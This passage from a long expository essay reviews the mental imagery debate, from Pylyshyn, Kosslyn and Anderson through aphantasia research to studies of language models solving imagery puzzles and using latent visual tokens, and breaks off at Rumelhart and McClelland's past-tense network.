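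Anderson replied that these points count only against a single, unlabelled picture. He described a memory for a chess position made up of several small, overlapping pictures of parts of the board, some with verbal labels such as "knight attacks king". Links connect the pictures but need not record exactly how they fit together. Such a memory can be searched by description, lose one meaningful piece at a time, and be vague about where the pieces go. Anderson thought Pylyshyn's arguments couldn't rule out this kind of memory, though he didn't think people remember chess positions this way.

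Geoffrey Hinton's 1979 demonstrations are harder to answer in this way. He asked people to imagine a wire cube on a table, then tip it until it balanced on one corner, with the opposite corner directly above. He then asked them to point to the remaining corners. Most people pointed to four corners, arranged in a square halfway up.

A cube has eight corners, so six remain besides the top and bottom ones. Three of them are a third of the way up and three are two thirds of the way up, so none is halfway up. If the edges are 1 unit long, the top corner is √3, or about 1.73 units, above the table. The edges between the six corners form a zigzag around the middle, like the rim of a crown.

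People who can picture a cube well fail to picture the same cube tilted. If they were rotating an accurate mental picture, the corners would move to the right places. Hinton explains the failure by proposing that people represent a cube as a structure of parts, such as an upper and a lower square joined by four upright edges, and that this structure is of little use once the cube stands on a corner. Kosslyn could reply that people generate the wrong picture from long-term memory, and the cube example alone can't rule that out.

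In a commentary on the paper by Kosslyn and colleagues, Hinton gives an example in which the image itself is easy to form. Imagine an upright triangle with equal sides, and an upside-down triangle of the same size whose tip rests on the middle of the first one's base. How many parallelograms are there? People often find the diamond in the centre, but the other two are much harder to find in the image than in a drawing:

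```
____________
\    /\    /
 \  /  \  /
  \/    \/
  /\    /\
 /  \  /  \
/____\/____\
```

The other two run from the bottom left to the top right and from the bottom right to the top left. Someone who holds this pattern in an array ought to be able to inspect it again and find them. People can reinterpret very simple images, such as a capital N that becomes a Z when turned on its side. But they generally seem to keep the division into parts that they used to build the image.

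Hinton proposed that a mental image is a description of an object's parts and their positions in three dimensions, along with where each part lies relative to the viewer. In this account, people rotate the object by changing the numbers for its orientation. The proposal would also explain why people need to zoom in on details. Suppose every position is accurate to within one unit. If two parts are 20 units apart, the error hardly matters, but if they are only two units apart, it can hide which is on the left. Hinton admitted that he couldn't explain why people would find it easier to change the numbers gradually than all at once.

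### What people know about seeing

Pylyshyn also questioned whether response times reveal anything about format. *Mental imagery* (Pylyshyn, 2002) illustrates the problem with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before one short pulse, except after a certain pattern of long and short ones. The box's wiring doesn't explain this regularity. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the regularity comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c". The same box could send words in a language without that rule.

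Pylyshyn thinks scanning times may reflect what people know about movement. If someone imagines a black dot crossing the island at a steady speed, she has to have it arrive later at more distant places to imagine the journey correctly. She does this because she knows that longer journeys take longer. Pylyshyn calls this knowledge tacit because she uses it without having to state it. The times would then rise with distance whatever format the map was in. A format doesn't produce this pattern merely because it represents distances. As Pylyshyn notes in his commentary on Kosslyn's paper, a pocket calculator can get from one represented location to another without taking longer when the locations are further apart.

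Pylyshyn proposed a test to separate the two explanations. If an effect changes in a sensible way when people's beliefs or goals change, it doesn't come from the fixed machinery of the mind, which he calls the cognitive architecture. He calls such an effect "cognitively penetrable".

Charles Richman, David Mitchell and Steven Reznick (1979) investigated a related worry, that participants may produce the results they think the experimenter wants. They described a scanning experiment to people who didn't take part in one, and asked how long they would need to scan a short and a long distance. People predicted longer times for the longer distance. Mitchell and Richman then asked people to predict times for 21 distances, as in the island experiment, and the predictions matched the pattern in the real results. Richman's team also had people scan an imagined map with two roads of equal length,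 one with a sign reading "80 miles" and the other "20 miles". People took longer to scan the road with the 80-mile sign.

Kosslyn and colleagues replied that people will predict almost anything if a question suggests it. They told 29 people that some objects on a map were closely associated, such as a tree and grass, and others weren't. These people predicted scanning times of 1.66 seconds for associated pairs and 2.93 seconds for the rest, although real scanning shows no such difference. Another 26 people, told that objects close together might be hard to tell apart, predicted 2.32 seconds for the short distance and 1.28 seconds for the long one, the reverse of what happens in real scanning. These replies are effective against the questionnaire with two distances, but less so against the predictions for 21 distances, which matched real scanning without any misleading hint.

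Kosslyn's team had better evidence from the scanning experiments themselves. Participants who guessed afterwards that the study was about distance and time showed no stronger distance effect than the others. In a study by Kathryn Spoehr and her colleague Williams, people judged whether three landmarks on an imagined map lay in a straight line. Nobody mentioned scanning, yet response times still rose with distance. Results also contradicted the researchers' own predictions several times. For example, they had expected the distance effect to disappear when people zoomed in on one object and kept the rest of the map out of view, but it didn't.

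This makes it unlikely that participants were just trying to please the experimenters. But it doesn't answer Pylyshyn's objection, which doesn't depend on their guessing the hypothesis. Someone can sincerely imagine glancing from the hut to the tree by using what she knows about glancing.

Pylyshyn therefore looked for tasks in which people use an image but have no reason to imagine a journey. In experiments he reported in 1981, people pictured a map and imagined a light going out in one place as another came on elsewhere, or judged the compass direction from one place to another. Distance no longer affected their response times. This shows that people can move their attention from one place in an image to another without crossing the space in between. Kosslyn's program can do that too, by blinking. Pylyshyn objected that the array then explains very little, because if some other part of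 the program controls whether to scan or jump, and how fast, that part is producing the response times.

The tacit-knowledge explanation is less convincing for rotation. In many rotation experiments, the instructions don't mention images or turning, and participants only have to say correctly whether two figures match, so they have no obvious reason to simulate a slow turn. Pylyshyn used a different argument for rotation. In *What has language to do with perception?*, he points out that the speed of rotation depends on the figure and the task, and concludes that rotation can't be one of the mind's basic operations. In his experiments, people mentally rotated a shape and decided whether a smaller figure was part of it. Their response times rose less steeply with the angle when the smaller figure was a natural-looking part, and also changed with practice.

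Kosslyn and colleagues replied that an awkward part may be harder to find in a tilted shape, which would slow the comparison rather than the rotation. They added that practice speeds up nearly every mental process. Their program rotates images piece by piece, so the results count mainly against theories in which the whole image rotates at once.

By 2002, Pylyshyn was defending what he called a null hypothesis, that reasoning with images uses the same format as other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. He admitted that he didn't really believe this "in my heart of hearts", but thought nobody had yet specified how the formats differed.

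### Anderson's translation argument

The psychologist John Anderson thought that neither side could use response times to establish which representation people use, because a representation can only be tested together with the processes that use it. If the representation is changed, the processes can always be changed to compensate, as long as the two representations draw the same distinctions.

His argument divides a theory of the mind into three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one internal representation into another. Decoding, D, turns an internal representation into a response. Suppose that in the original theory the representations are pictures, and that f translates pictures into descriptions. The translation must be one-to-one, so that no two pictures share a description, and there must be a way to compute the reverse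 translation, f⁻¹. We can then construct a theory that uses descriptions:

- E\*(S) = f(E(S)): encode the stimulus as a picture, then translate it into a description.
- T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))): translate the description x into a picture, transform the picture, then translate the result back.
- D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)): translate the description into a picture, then choose the response.

When these processes run in sequence, each translation cancels the reverse translation that follows it. After n transformations, the picture theory contains the picture Tⁿ(E(S)), and the description theory contains f(Tⁿ(E(S))), its translation. Both therefore give the same response:

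D\*(T\*ⁿ(E\*(S))) = D(Tⁿ(E(S)))

Because the two theories go through matching steps, they also predict the same response times, provided that each step takes equally long in both.

A small flag shows how this works. Suppose that a person has to decide whether a tilted flag is normal or a mirror image. In the picture theory, the flag is an array of nine cells, in which + is a fixed centre, # is the top of the pole and o is the cloth. When a normal flag is upright, the cloth is one cell clockwise from the top of the pole. The flag below starts out tilted by 90°, and the process T moves both marks one cell anticlockwise around the edge:

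```
Start      Step 1     Step 2
. . .      . . #      . # o
. + #      . + o      . + .
. . o      . . .      . . .
```

After two steps, the flag is upright and matches the stored array for a normal flag, so the person answers "normal". In the description theory, the same flag is a pair of propositions:

| | Pole | Cloth |
|---|---|---|
| Start | AT(POLE, EAST) | AT(CLOTH, SOUTHEAST) |
| Step 1 | AT(POLE, NORTHEAST) | AT(CLOTH, EAST) |
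| Step 2 | AT(POLE, NORTH) | AT(CLOTH, NORTHEAST) |

The translation f pairs each cell at the edge with a compass direction. Following the recipe, T\* would draw the array, move the marks and write down their new directions, but it can get the same result more simply by replacing each direction with the next one anticlockwise. Both theories need two steps for 90° and four for 180°. If a step of 45° takes three quarters of a second, both match the speed that Shepard and Metzler found.

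Anderson used the letter R as an example. In one theory it is a grid of ones and zeros, and in the other it is a list of propositions about the lengths, end points and angles of six line segments. In the propositional theory, rotating the letter only requires changing the angles relative to an axis. Anderson thought this theory was, if anything, the more plausible of the two. He also noted that, conversely, a theory with pictures and words can imitate one with propositions.

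### Objections to the translation

Kosslyn and colleagues objected that the propositional theory gives no reason for people to rotate anything. In the flag example, a person could store the shape separately from the orientation, as CLOCKWISE-FROM(CLOTH, POLE). This is true of a normal flag at any angle and false of its mirror image, so the person could answer immediately. Under the picture theory, the person must turn the flag before comparing the arrays. This gives the picture theory an advantage in explaining why people rotate images, but not why they do so gradually. A computer can turn an array by 180° in one step as easily as by 10°. Anderson concluded that small steps are an added assumption in both theories.

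Frederick Hayes-Roth and Pylyshyn each published a reply to Anderson in 1979, and both questioned whether the imitation would still work once processing time counted. The recipe for T\* replaces one operation with three. To match the original theory's speed, the imitating theory has to translate in both directions and transform the picture in the time the original needs for the transformation alone. Anderson had noticed this and answered that one could assume faster operations, since nobody knew how fast the brain could perform them. His critics considered that too convenient. If a theory matches the data only because someone has adjusted its speeds to fit another theory, it explains less than that theory, and there may be no plausible machinery that runs at those speeds.

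This is a good reply to the general recipe, but a weaker one to the flag and the letter R, where a direct operation on the propositions replaces all three.

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, in another commentary on Kosslyn's paper, raised a different problem, which is that some descriptions fit more than one picture. Suppose someone hears that the cup is on the right of the saucer and that the saucer is on the left of the plate. The order from left to right could be saucer, cup, plate or saucer, plate, cup. Anyone who pictures one of these has added information and can't recover the original description from the picture. The translation isn't one-to-one, so Anderson's proof doesn't apply. Anderson could allow several pictures with a note that their order is unknown, as in his chess example, but he would then be defending pictures with labels rather than pictures alone.

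### Other kinds of evidence

Anderson didn't conclude that the question was meaningless, and considered three other ways to choose between theories. One was parsimony. A single propositional format would need only one set of laws for everything people remember, but if visual and verbal information followed different laws, the theory would need more and more exceptions. The evidence was mixed. In Anderson's own experiments, learning new facts interfered with memory for faces and for verbal descriptions in much the same way. But Lynn Cooper and Peter Podgorny found that people recognised polygons with 24 corners as quickly as polygons with six, which suggested that they were comparing whole shapes at once. Anderson suspected that the test was too easy, because the wrong answers for complicated polygons also had more corners out of place.

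Anderson's second criterion, efficiency, favours several formats. The programming language LISP originally represented everything as lists, but programmers later added arrays for spatial data and strings for text because lists were too slow for some jobs. Anderson found it plausible that people had similarly evolved separate formats for spatial, sequential and abstract information. He noticed that parsimony suggested the opposite.

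The third is physiology. Anderson would have accepted a grid of brain activity that matched an object's shape as strong evidence for a picture, but he thought researchers were unlikely to find one. In 1978 the main physiological evidence was that the right half of the brain seemed better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones. Anderson pointed out that the two halves might use different procedures on the same propositions. Brain imaging later gave researchers a more direct way to look for such a grid.

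### What response times can rule out

Anderson's argument still allows behavioural evidence to rule out some theories, because any experiment that refutes one pairing of representation and process also refutes every pairing that makes the same predictions. The island experiment, for example, rules out the idea that people who follow the instruction to scan jump to the next entry in a list, with every jump taking equally long. The result is consistent with an array with a moving focus, and also with a list of coordinates that a process changes a little at a time. In both, the person passes through intermediate states, and longer distances require more of them. Shepard and Metzler's results support the same conclusion for rotation. Response times can provide evidence about the order and number of the steps, but the steps could operate on either format.

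Behaviour can also show that a representation's format isn't tied to one sense. Gloria Marmor and Larry Zaback (1976) gave blind people a mental rotation task, and the participants' response times rose with the angle of rotation, as sighted people's do. The representation they rotated was therefore spatial but not necessarily visual.

Response times are better evidence of how knowledge is represented in use than of how it is stored. Kosslyn's program stores its points as distances and angles, but it could store them as rows and columns and convert them when forming an image. Thomas Moran, a computer scientist who had built a propositional model of imagery, wrote in his commentary that experiments were nowhere near precise enough to distinguish the two. Someone who learns the island map in the evening might store it overnight as coordinates, propositions or a drawing. If she can rebuild the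 same image in the morning, scanning from the hut to the tree will take her the same time whichever format she used.

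## Picture puzzles solved with and without mental pictures

Response times couldn't show whether people think with pictures, so another approach is to look for a task that people couldn't do at all without a picture. Many psychologists thought they had found one in a puzzle where people imagine a capital D, turn it 90 degrees to the left, attach a capital J to the bottom, and say what the result looks like.

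```
    _______
  /         \
 /___________\
       |
       |
       |
    \__/
```

The answer is an umbrella. *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) gave students puzzles like this. *Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) gave them to language models, which have no obvious place to keep a picture, and the best models outperformed people.

### The umbrella and the duck-rabbit

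Finke's team were answering Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg, who had reported in 1985 that people can't reinterpret their mental images. Chambers and Reisberg used ambiguous figures such as the duck-rabbit, a drawing of a head whose beak can also be seen as a pair of ears. Participants saw one of the animals in the drawing, pictured the figure once it was gone, and tried to find the other animal in their mental image. None of them did, although they had practised on other ambiguous figures. Yet when they drew the figure from memory, they could see the second animal in their drawing. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that an image contains an interpretation and nothing more basic that could support a different one. This was a problem for picture theories, since people should be able to see either animal in a mental picture of the duck-rabbit.

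Finke's team read their puzzles aloud, so nobody could have noticed the answer while looking at a drawing. In one experiment, 12 students combined shapes such as an H and an X in their minds. They reported 159 new forms across six patterns, including the letter M and a tilted hourglass. In another, 12 different students worked through six puzzles like the umbrella one and guessed the object after every step. No guesses were right after the first step, and three of the 72 were right after the second, all for an hourglass that the last step only rotated. So the students weren't guessing the answers from the first part of the instructions.

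Afterwards, the students drew what they had imagined. They had followed the instructions exactly in 48 of the 72 trials, and had named the object in 23 of those. The umbrella and a musical note accounted for 18 of the 23 successes. Ten of the 11 students who correctly assembled the umbrella recognised it, but nobody who correctly assembled the clock face or the yield sign did.

Finke and colleagues argue that the shapes of "D" and "J" suggest an umbrella but their meanings don't, so an image must contain information about shape that people can reinterpret. They compare two machines that each point a camera at a checkerboard, store the pattern of light and dark as a grid, and record that the checkers form an X. Once the board is gone, one machine deletes its grid and the other keeps it. Only the machine with the grid can then determine whether the checkers also formed a tilted plus sign. In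 the umbrella experiment, people were more like the machine that kept its grid.

This is a good argument against Chambers and Reisberg's strongest claim, but it doesn't show that the task requires a picture. A D is a straight line with a curve on its right. Turning it to the left puts the line at the bottom and the curve on top, and the J adds a stem that ends in a hook. "A dome on a hooked stick" describes an umbrella, and someone could reach that description without a grid, much as one rotates a letter in Anderson's propositional theory by changing the angles of its lines. The task also provides little evidence about storage. The students had to know what a D, a J and an umbrella look like, but they could have stored each one as a list of strokes.

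Finke's team also had to explain why the duck-rabbit doesn't reverse in imagery. Switching from the duck to the rabbit means reinterpreting every part at once, because the beak becomes the ears and the front of the head becomes the back. They suggest that an early, automatic stage of vision makes such changes, and that mental images enter the visual system only after that stage. In the umbrella puzzle, by contrast, the instructions already specify where each part goes. They also suggest that the parts of an image fade too quickly for the whole figure to be present at once.

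In *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*, Slezak questioned the methods behind these results. He used shapes that look like one thing upright and another after a quarter turn. People who had memorised a shape couldn't recognise the second object by turning the shape in their minds, though they could by turning the drawing. Later experiments, including one by Fred Mast and Kosslyn in 2002, found that some people can see the second interpretation of an ambiguous figure in a mental image. Mental images therefore seem to preserve some geometry, but people can get much less information from them than from a drawing.

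### Looking for the picture in the brain

By the 1990s, researchers could use brain scanners to look for the grid of activity that Anderson would have accepted as evidence for a picture. The primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain, contains a map of the retina, with the centre of gaze at the very back and the edges of the visual field further forward. In 1995, Kosslyn and three colleagues scanned people while they closed their eyes and pictured objects at different sizes. Larger images produced activity further forward, just as larger objects do when people look at them.

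Later researchers tried to work out from brain activity what someone was imagining, a method called decoding. Pearson (2014), in *New directions in mental-imagery research*, counts it among the new tools that made imagery easier to study. Thomas Naselaris and colleagues built a model of how the early visual areas respond to photographs, then used it to identify, with better than chance accuracy, which remembered artwork a person was picturing. In their review *Mental Imagery*, Pearson, Naselaris and colleagues (2015) concluded that imagery works like a weak form of perception and uses a depictive format.

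Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) argue that people don't always rely on propositions and can also use at least one other format, a depictive one. *The heterogeneity of mental representation* announces the end of the imagery debate in its subtitle, but this claim is more modest. It would refute the view that all thought is propositional, but it doesn't establish which format a person uses for a particular puzzle.

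Pylyshyn accepted that the mapped areas are active during imagery, but asked whether the layout of the activity explains anything people do with images. The map in the cortex is flat, has edges, and moves with the eyes, whereas people can imagine a room that extends in depth and continues behind them. They also scan and rotate images in depth as easily as in a plane. Kosslyn's own array doesn't need neighbouring cells to be physically adjacent, so a map on the cortex doesn't show that the brain uses distances on it. Decoding has a similar limit, since being able to read the activity with software doesn't show that another part of the brain reads it.

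Kosslyn and colleagues came closer to testing this in 1999, when they used magnetic pulses to disrupt the primary visual cortex. People then compared sets of stripes, either by looking at them or by picturing them from memory. The pulses slowed people down in both cases. This suggests that imagery uses the area, but it doesn't show that the area's layout matters, because the pulses would also disrupt information stored there in some other format.

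Farah (1987) argued in *Is visual imagery really visual?* that evidence from brain damage is harder to explain by what people know about seeing. Edoardo Bisiach and Claudio Luzzatti asked two patients who ignored the left side of space to imagine standing in Milan's cathedral square. The patients left out buildings on their left. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they named buildings they had just omitted and left out those they had named before. So they had stored the whole square but couldn't use half of it from a given viewpoint. A mental picture with a damaged left side would explain this, but so would difficulty attending to the left side of any spatial representation.

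Farah and two colleagues later tested a woman before and after surgeons removed the visual cortex on one side of her brain. After the surgery, she could form mental images only about half as wide as before, but just as tall, as one would expect if she had lost half of an internal screen. Pylyshyn replied that she had also had time to learn that her field of vision was narrower, and could have adjusted what she imagined to match. Other patients show that sight or imagery can be impaired without the other. One man, known as C.K., couldn't recognise most objects by sight after a head injury, but could draw them from memory in detail. Imagery and perception evidently share some mechanisms, but not all.

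Blind people can also rotate shapes mentally, but their images differ from sighted people's. In a study by Aries Arditi and colleagues, people who had been blind from birth didn't report that imagined objects take up less of the view when they are further away. This result fits both Kosslyn's and Pylyshyn's theories. Kosslyn argues that blind people lack the visual experience from which people build such images, while Pylyshyn argues that they don't know about perspective and so don't include it when they work out how things would look.

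### People who report no images

Between 1% and 4% of people say they have no conscious mental images, a condition called aphantasia. McCarty and Morales report that people with aphantasia perform almost as well as everyone else on many imagery tasks. They should fail if tasks like the umbrella puzzle need a picture and that picture is what people experience as an image. In a 2024 study of mental rotation by Lachlan Kay and colleagues, they were slower but more accurate. However, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, point out that people with aphantasia do worse at visual search, which means looking for a particular item among others.

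One explanation is that people without mental pictures solve the tasks in words. They often say they do, and a verbal strategy could account for slow but accurate rotation. But people are poor judges of how they reach their answers, and a D and a J are much easier to describe than one of Shepard and Metzler's ten-cube objects. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) argues that mental rotation is especially hard to put into words because it requires continuous changes to a spatial representation. A verbal strategy that works for letters may therefore not explain rotation.

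Another explanation is that people with aphantasia have images but aren't conscious of them. In a 2025 article, Matthias Michel, Jorge Morales and two colleagues compare this to blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they say they can't see. Evidence from binocular rivalry counts against the idea. When each eye sees a different pattern, people become aware of one pattern at a time, and imagining one beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. In 2018, Rebecca Keogh and Joel Pearson found that this effect is almost absent in people with aphantasia.

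In a brain-imaging study, *Imageless imagery in aphantasia revealed by early visual cortex decoding*, Chang and colleagues (2025) could tell from activity in the primary visual cortex which pattern people with aphantasia were trying to imagine. A decoder trained on patterns people had seen also worked on imagined patterns in people with ordinary imagery, but not in people with aphantasia. So some information about the pattern reaches the visual cortex in aphantasia, but in a form unlike perception, which makes it weak evidence for an unconscious picture.

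The explanation that fits best, I think, is that they have lost one kind of imagery and kept another.

Object imagery represents how things look, including their colour and surface, while spatial imagery represents where things are. Ian Phillips defended this view in 2025. Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues had found support for it in 2021, when they asked people to draw photographs of rooms from memory. People with aphantasia drew fewer objects and used less colour, but placed the objects about as accurately as others did. Farah had described brain-damaged patients with a similar pattern. The umbrella puzzle depends mostly on where the parts go, so spatial imagery might be enough to solve it.

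But this doesn't settle the question of format. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* notes that Kosslyn himself describes a spatial image as a configuration of points in space. Such a configuration could preserve distances, as a picture does, or consist of coordinates. Questionnaires may also group together people whose imagery differs. Schwarzkopf (2024) describes some people who experience images as if superimposed on what they see, and others who don't "see" images but can still have a clear visual representation of, say, a face. Someone in the second group might report having no imagery.

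### Language models and the umbrella puzzle

McCarty and Morales used 60 puzzles, 12 from Finke's team and 48 new ones that couldn't have been in the models' training data. One of the new puzzles puts two small o's side by side, a third on top, and a v underneath, which looks like an ice cream or a bunch of balloons. They also tested 100 people, who each listened to recordings of 15 puzzles and weren't allowed to draw. Since many answers are debatable, 376 other people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the finished shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The final score averages their ratings with the researchers' own.

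| Who answered | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3 with generated images | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with generated images | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| GPT-4.1 with generated images | 1.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.91 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b also scored below people. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly outscored people, but o3's lead missed the stricter statistical threshold that McCarty and Morales set because they were making 18 comparisons. Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the study, came out in November 2025.

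Models did better when they reasoned longer before answering. GPT-5 scored 2.04 with minimal reasoning, 2.53 with low, 2.97 with medium and 3.35 with high, although the last increase could be due to chance. McCarty and Morales take this as a sign that the models rely on language to solve the puzzles. The result fits that view, but longer reasoning also gives a model more computation, which could help whatever format the model uses.

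o3's score fell from 3.13 to 2.77 when it generated an image at each step with OpenAI's image generator and used the images to answer. Images made no significant difference for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These results don't rule out that accurate pictures would help, because image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes, and o3 may have been working from bad drawings.

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations for the models' success. The models might reason purely in propositions, knowing about shapes only from text. They might reason in propositions but also draw on visual knowledge that they gained from training on images and converted into a language-like form. Or they might form inner pictures. McCarty and Morales doubt that the models form pictures, because models are so unreliable at composing images. The first explanation is hard to test with these results,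 since leading models also train on images. Qwen 3 VL, which can take images as input, scored higher than the text-only Qwen 3, but the difference wasn't significant.

McCarty and Morales conclude that the results seriously challenge the idea that the task requires a pictorial format. This seems right about the task, and the description "dome on a hooked stick" shows how words could be enough. It is less clear that the models' own representations are propositional. A model that reads and writes text still computes with long lists of numbers, and these can contain spatial information. Wu and colleagues trained a model to solve mazes with the coordinates in its written reasoning hidden. They could then predict the hidden coordinates almost perfectly from the model's internal activity. McCarty and Morales allow that the models may represent spatial relations in some way like this.

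A model's success at the puzzle doesn't show how people do it. In the human sample, vividness of imagery didn't predict performance. The one person with complete aphantasia came fifth out of 100, and four of the seven people with the most vivid imagery scored well below the middle. This suggests that a vivid image isn't much help, but one person with aphantasia is very little evidence, and the questionnaire measures what people experience rather than the format of the mental representations they use.

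### When generated pictures help

*MentisOculi* (2026), which gave models multi-step visual problems, helps explain why pictures made o3 worse. It found that generated images usually didn't improve the models' answers. Errors accumulated from one image to the next, but bad drawing was only part of the problem, because models also failed to benefit when they received correct images.

Wu and colleagues got better results by training a model to alternate between text and pictures. Pictures helped it predict where the holes in a folded sheet of paper will be after it is unfolded, follow a bouncing ball, and work out how a stack of cubes looks from another side. On paper folding, the model needed less than a quarter as many training examples to match one that reasoned in words. Pictures didn't help with mazes or with Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where a few coordinates describe everything that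 matters. *Reasoning with Image Generation* (2026) also reports gains from letting models generate images as they reason.

As with Simon's rectangle, pictures help when they make the necessary operations easier. The umbrella puzzle has only a few parts, all easy to name, so it is a poor test of whether a system needs pictures.

### Models with inner visual states

A model can use an image without drawing it. In *Machine Mental Imagery*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built Mirage, which produces something like an image internally. A language model normally turns its internal state into a word, then takes that word as its next input. At certain points, Mirage instead feeds the internal state straight back in as a "latent visual token".

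Mirage learns to produce its latent tokens in two stages. First, the researchers make a helpful picture for each training problem, such as a maze with the route drawn in. They convert the picture into lists of numbers and average these down to a few. The model learns to match its latent tokens to these averaged lists while also learning to write the surrounding text. In the second stage, the researchers stop requiring a match and train the model only on the text, so the tokens can change in whatever way helps it write the text. On maze planning, Mirage solved 58% of the problems when it reasoned step by step, compared with 47% for a model trained to reason in text alone.

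That improvement doesn't show that the model uses what the tokens contain. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, found that the latent tokens in three such systems were very similar whatever the image or question. When they replaced every latent token in one of the systems, Monet, with the same fixed list of numbers, accuracy on three tests changed by one percentage point or less, and on one of them it rose slightly. A model they trained to describe the imagined changes in words outperformed Monet.

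Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Imagery That Matters*, compared the roles of the tokens and the text. They recorded four models, Mirage, SkiLa, CoVT and Monet, reasoning through 100 problems each. They then replayed each record with one change and measured how much probability the model still assigned to its original answer. They removed the visual states, swapped them for states from another problem, or shuffled their order, and did the same to the written reasoning. To keep the comparison fair, they mostly left the sentence that stated the answer in place.

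In most cases, changing the text did more damage than changing the visual states. For Mirage, Luo and colleagues plotted the answer's log-probability after each change against its value before. A slope of 1 means the change has little effect, and lower slopes mean more damage. Removing the visual states gave a slope of 0.87, while removing the text gave 0.59. Shuffling gave 0.93 for the visual states and 0.68 for the text. Swapping gave nearly equal slopes of 0.94 and 0.92.

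They call this failure "mental simulation collapse" and trace it to the training. Making the tokens resemble a picture doesn't make the model use them, and training on text alone rewards a correct answer however the model reaches it. In their notation, a collapsed model has

I(y; z | q, v, t) ≈ 0

where y is the output, z the visual states, q the question, v the original image and t the text so far. The expression measures how much the visual states tell us about the output once we know everything else. Taken literally, it is zero for any state that a model computes entirely from q, v and t, even one it relies on, because such a state contains no new information. The better test is whether changing the state changes the answer, which is what their experiments measure.

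Collapsed models can still outperform the models they came from. Luo and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens give a model more computation, break its reasoning into steps, or change how it attends to the original image. Their tests don't distinguish between these explanations.

Their remedy, AnchorSim, has the model predict its next words twice, once with its visual states and once with them hidden. Training rewards it for making the two predictions differ. Since a model could do this by writing nonsense, it also learns to match a teacher, a slowly updated copy of itself that has seen the correct answer. The quantity that training minimises is

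L = L_distill + λ L_anchor

where L_distill is the distance from the teacher, L_anchor falls as the two predictions move apart, and λ sets how much that matters.

To test the result, they altered the first block of visual states and let the model redo the rest of its reasoning. Before AnchorSim, this changed 15–17% of the final answers and didn't reduce accuracy. Afterwards, it changed 29–37%, and accuracy fell by up to 9 points from 60%. The fall in accuracy is more informative than the changed answers, because the training directly rewards sensitivity to the visual states. *See2Think* (2026) found that corrupting a visual state can strongly affect a model's answer even when that state does little to help the model.

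Across nine tests, the average score rose from 48.9% for the original model to 59.7% after Mirage-style training, and to 62.4% with AnchorSim. Most of the gain therefore came before the model had learned to depend on its visual states. Luo and colleagues accept any state that depends on the image and helps with the answer, whether or not it is picture-like. AnchorSim therefore shows that a model can learn to use such states, but not what format they take.

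### Are human images idle?

A visual state can be useful even when it is built entirely from information already available, because it can make explicit what was only implicit. A student who knows the shapes of D and J still has to find the umbrella, even though those shapes provide all the information needed. Some critics think human imagery is what *Beyond self-report* calls an "epiphenomenal offshoot", a by-product that plays no part in thinking. One argument for this is that people build images from information they already have, so they can't learn anything new from them. The same reasoning would make every visual state in AnchorSim useless, since the model computes them all from its inputs, yet altering them makes its answers worse.

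The collapsed models show that the critics could be right about some systems. Training made these models' visual states resemble real pictures, yet their answers barely depended on those states. Finding picture-like activity in someone's visual cortex therefore doesn't rule out that the activity has no effect on their answers. The magnetic-pulse experiment is better evidence because it resembles removing the visual states from a model, and it slowed people down. The human equivalent of the swap test would be to replace a person's mental image of a D with one of another letter, leave everything else alone, and see whether she still finds the umbrella.

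## A network that learned the past tense of English verbs

Children learning English often say "went" correctly at first, later start saying "goed" or "wented" as well, and eventually settle on "went" again. Adults don't say "goed", so psychologists took the error as evidence that the child had learned a rule, "add -ed". In 1958, Jean Berko reported further evidence from experiments with invented verbs. Children who had learned to call an action "ricking" tended to say "ricked" for the past tense. On the symbolic account, such a child has stored the rule as an expression in some inner code, although she can't put it into words.

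Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), described a network that makes errors similar to children's without storing any rule. They compared it to a honeycomb, in which balls of wax pressing against each other form a regular pattern that a rule can describe, although the wax contains no statement of the rule.

### How the network represents "came"

The network receives the sounds of a verb's base form, such as "come", and produces the sounds of its past tense. Its units are either on or off and have no order, so Rumelhart and McClelland needed a way to turn a sequence of sounds into an unordered set. They borrowed an idea from the psychologist Wayne Wickelgren and split each word into overlapping triples, each made up of a sound and its two neighbours. With A for the vowel and # for the edge of the word, "came" becomes:

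```
#kA   kAm   Am#
```

A separate unit for every possible triple would have required over 40,000 input units and about two billion connections. It would also have made it hard to apply what the network learned about one sound to similar sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore described each sound by four features:

| | k | A | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | interrupted | vowel | interrupted |
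| Subtype | stop | low | nasal |
| Place in the mouth | back | front | front |
| Voicing or length | unvoiced | long | voiced |

Each unit stands for a triple of features, one from each sound. The outer two come from the same row of the table and the middle one can come from any row, so kAm activates 4 × 4 = 16 units. One of these stands for "interrupted, vowel, interrupted" and is also active for "map". The whole word activates at most 48 of the 460 units. Rumelhart and McClelland also switched on units for similar triples, which helps the network generalise.

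### A rule and an exception in the same weights

Each of the 460 input units connects to each of 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights, all of them zero before training. To produce a past tense, each output unit i adds up the weights from the active input units:

netᵢ = Σⱼ aⱼwᵢⱼ

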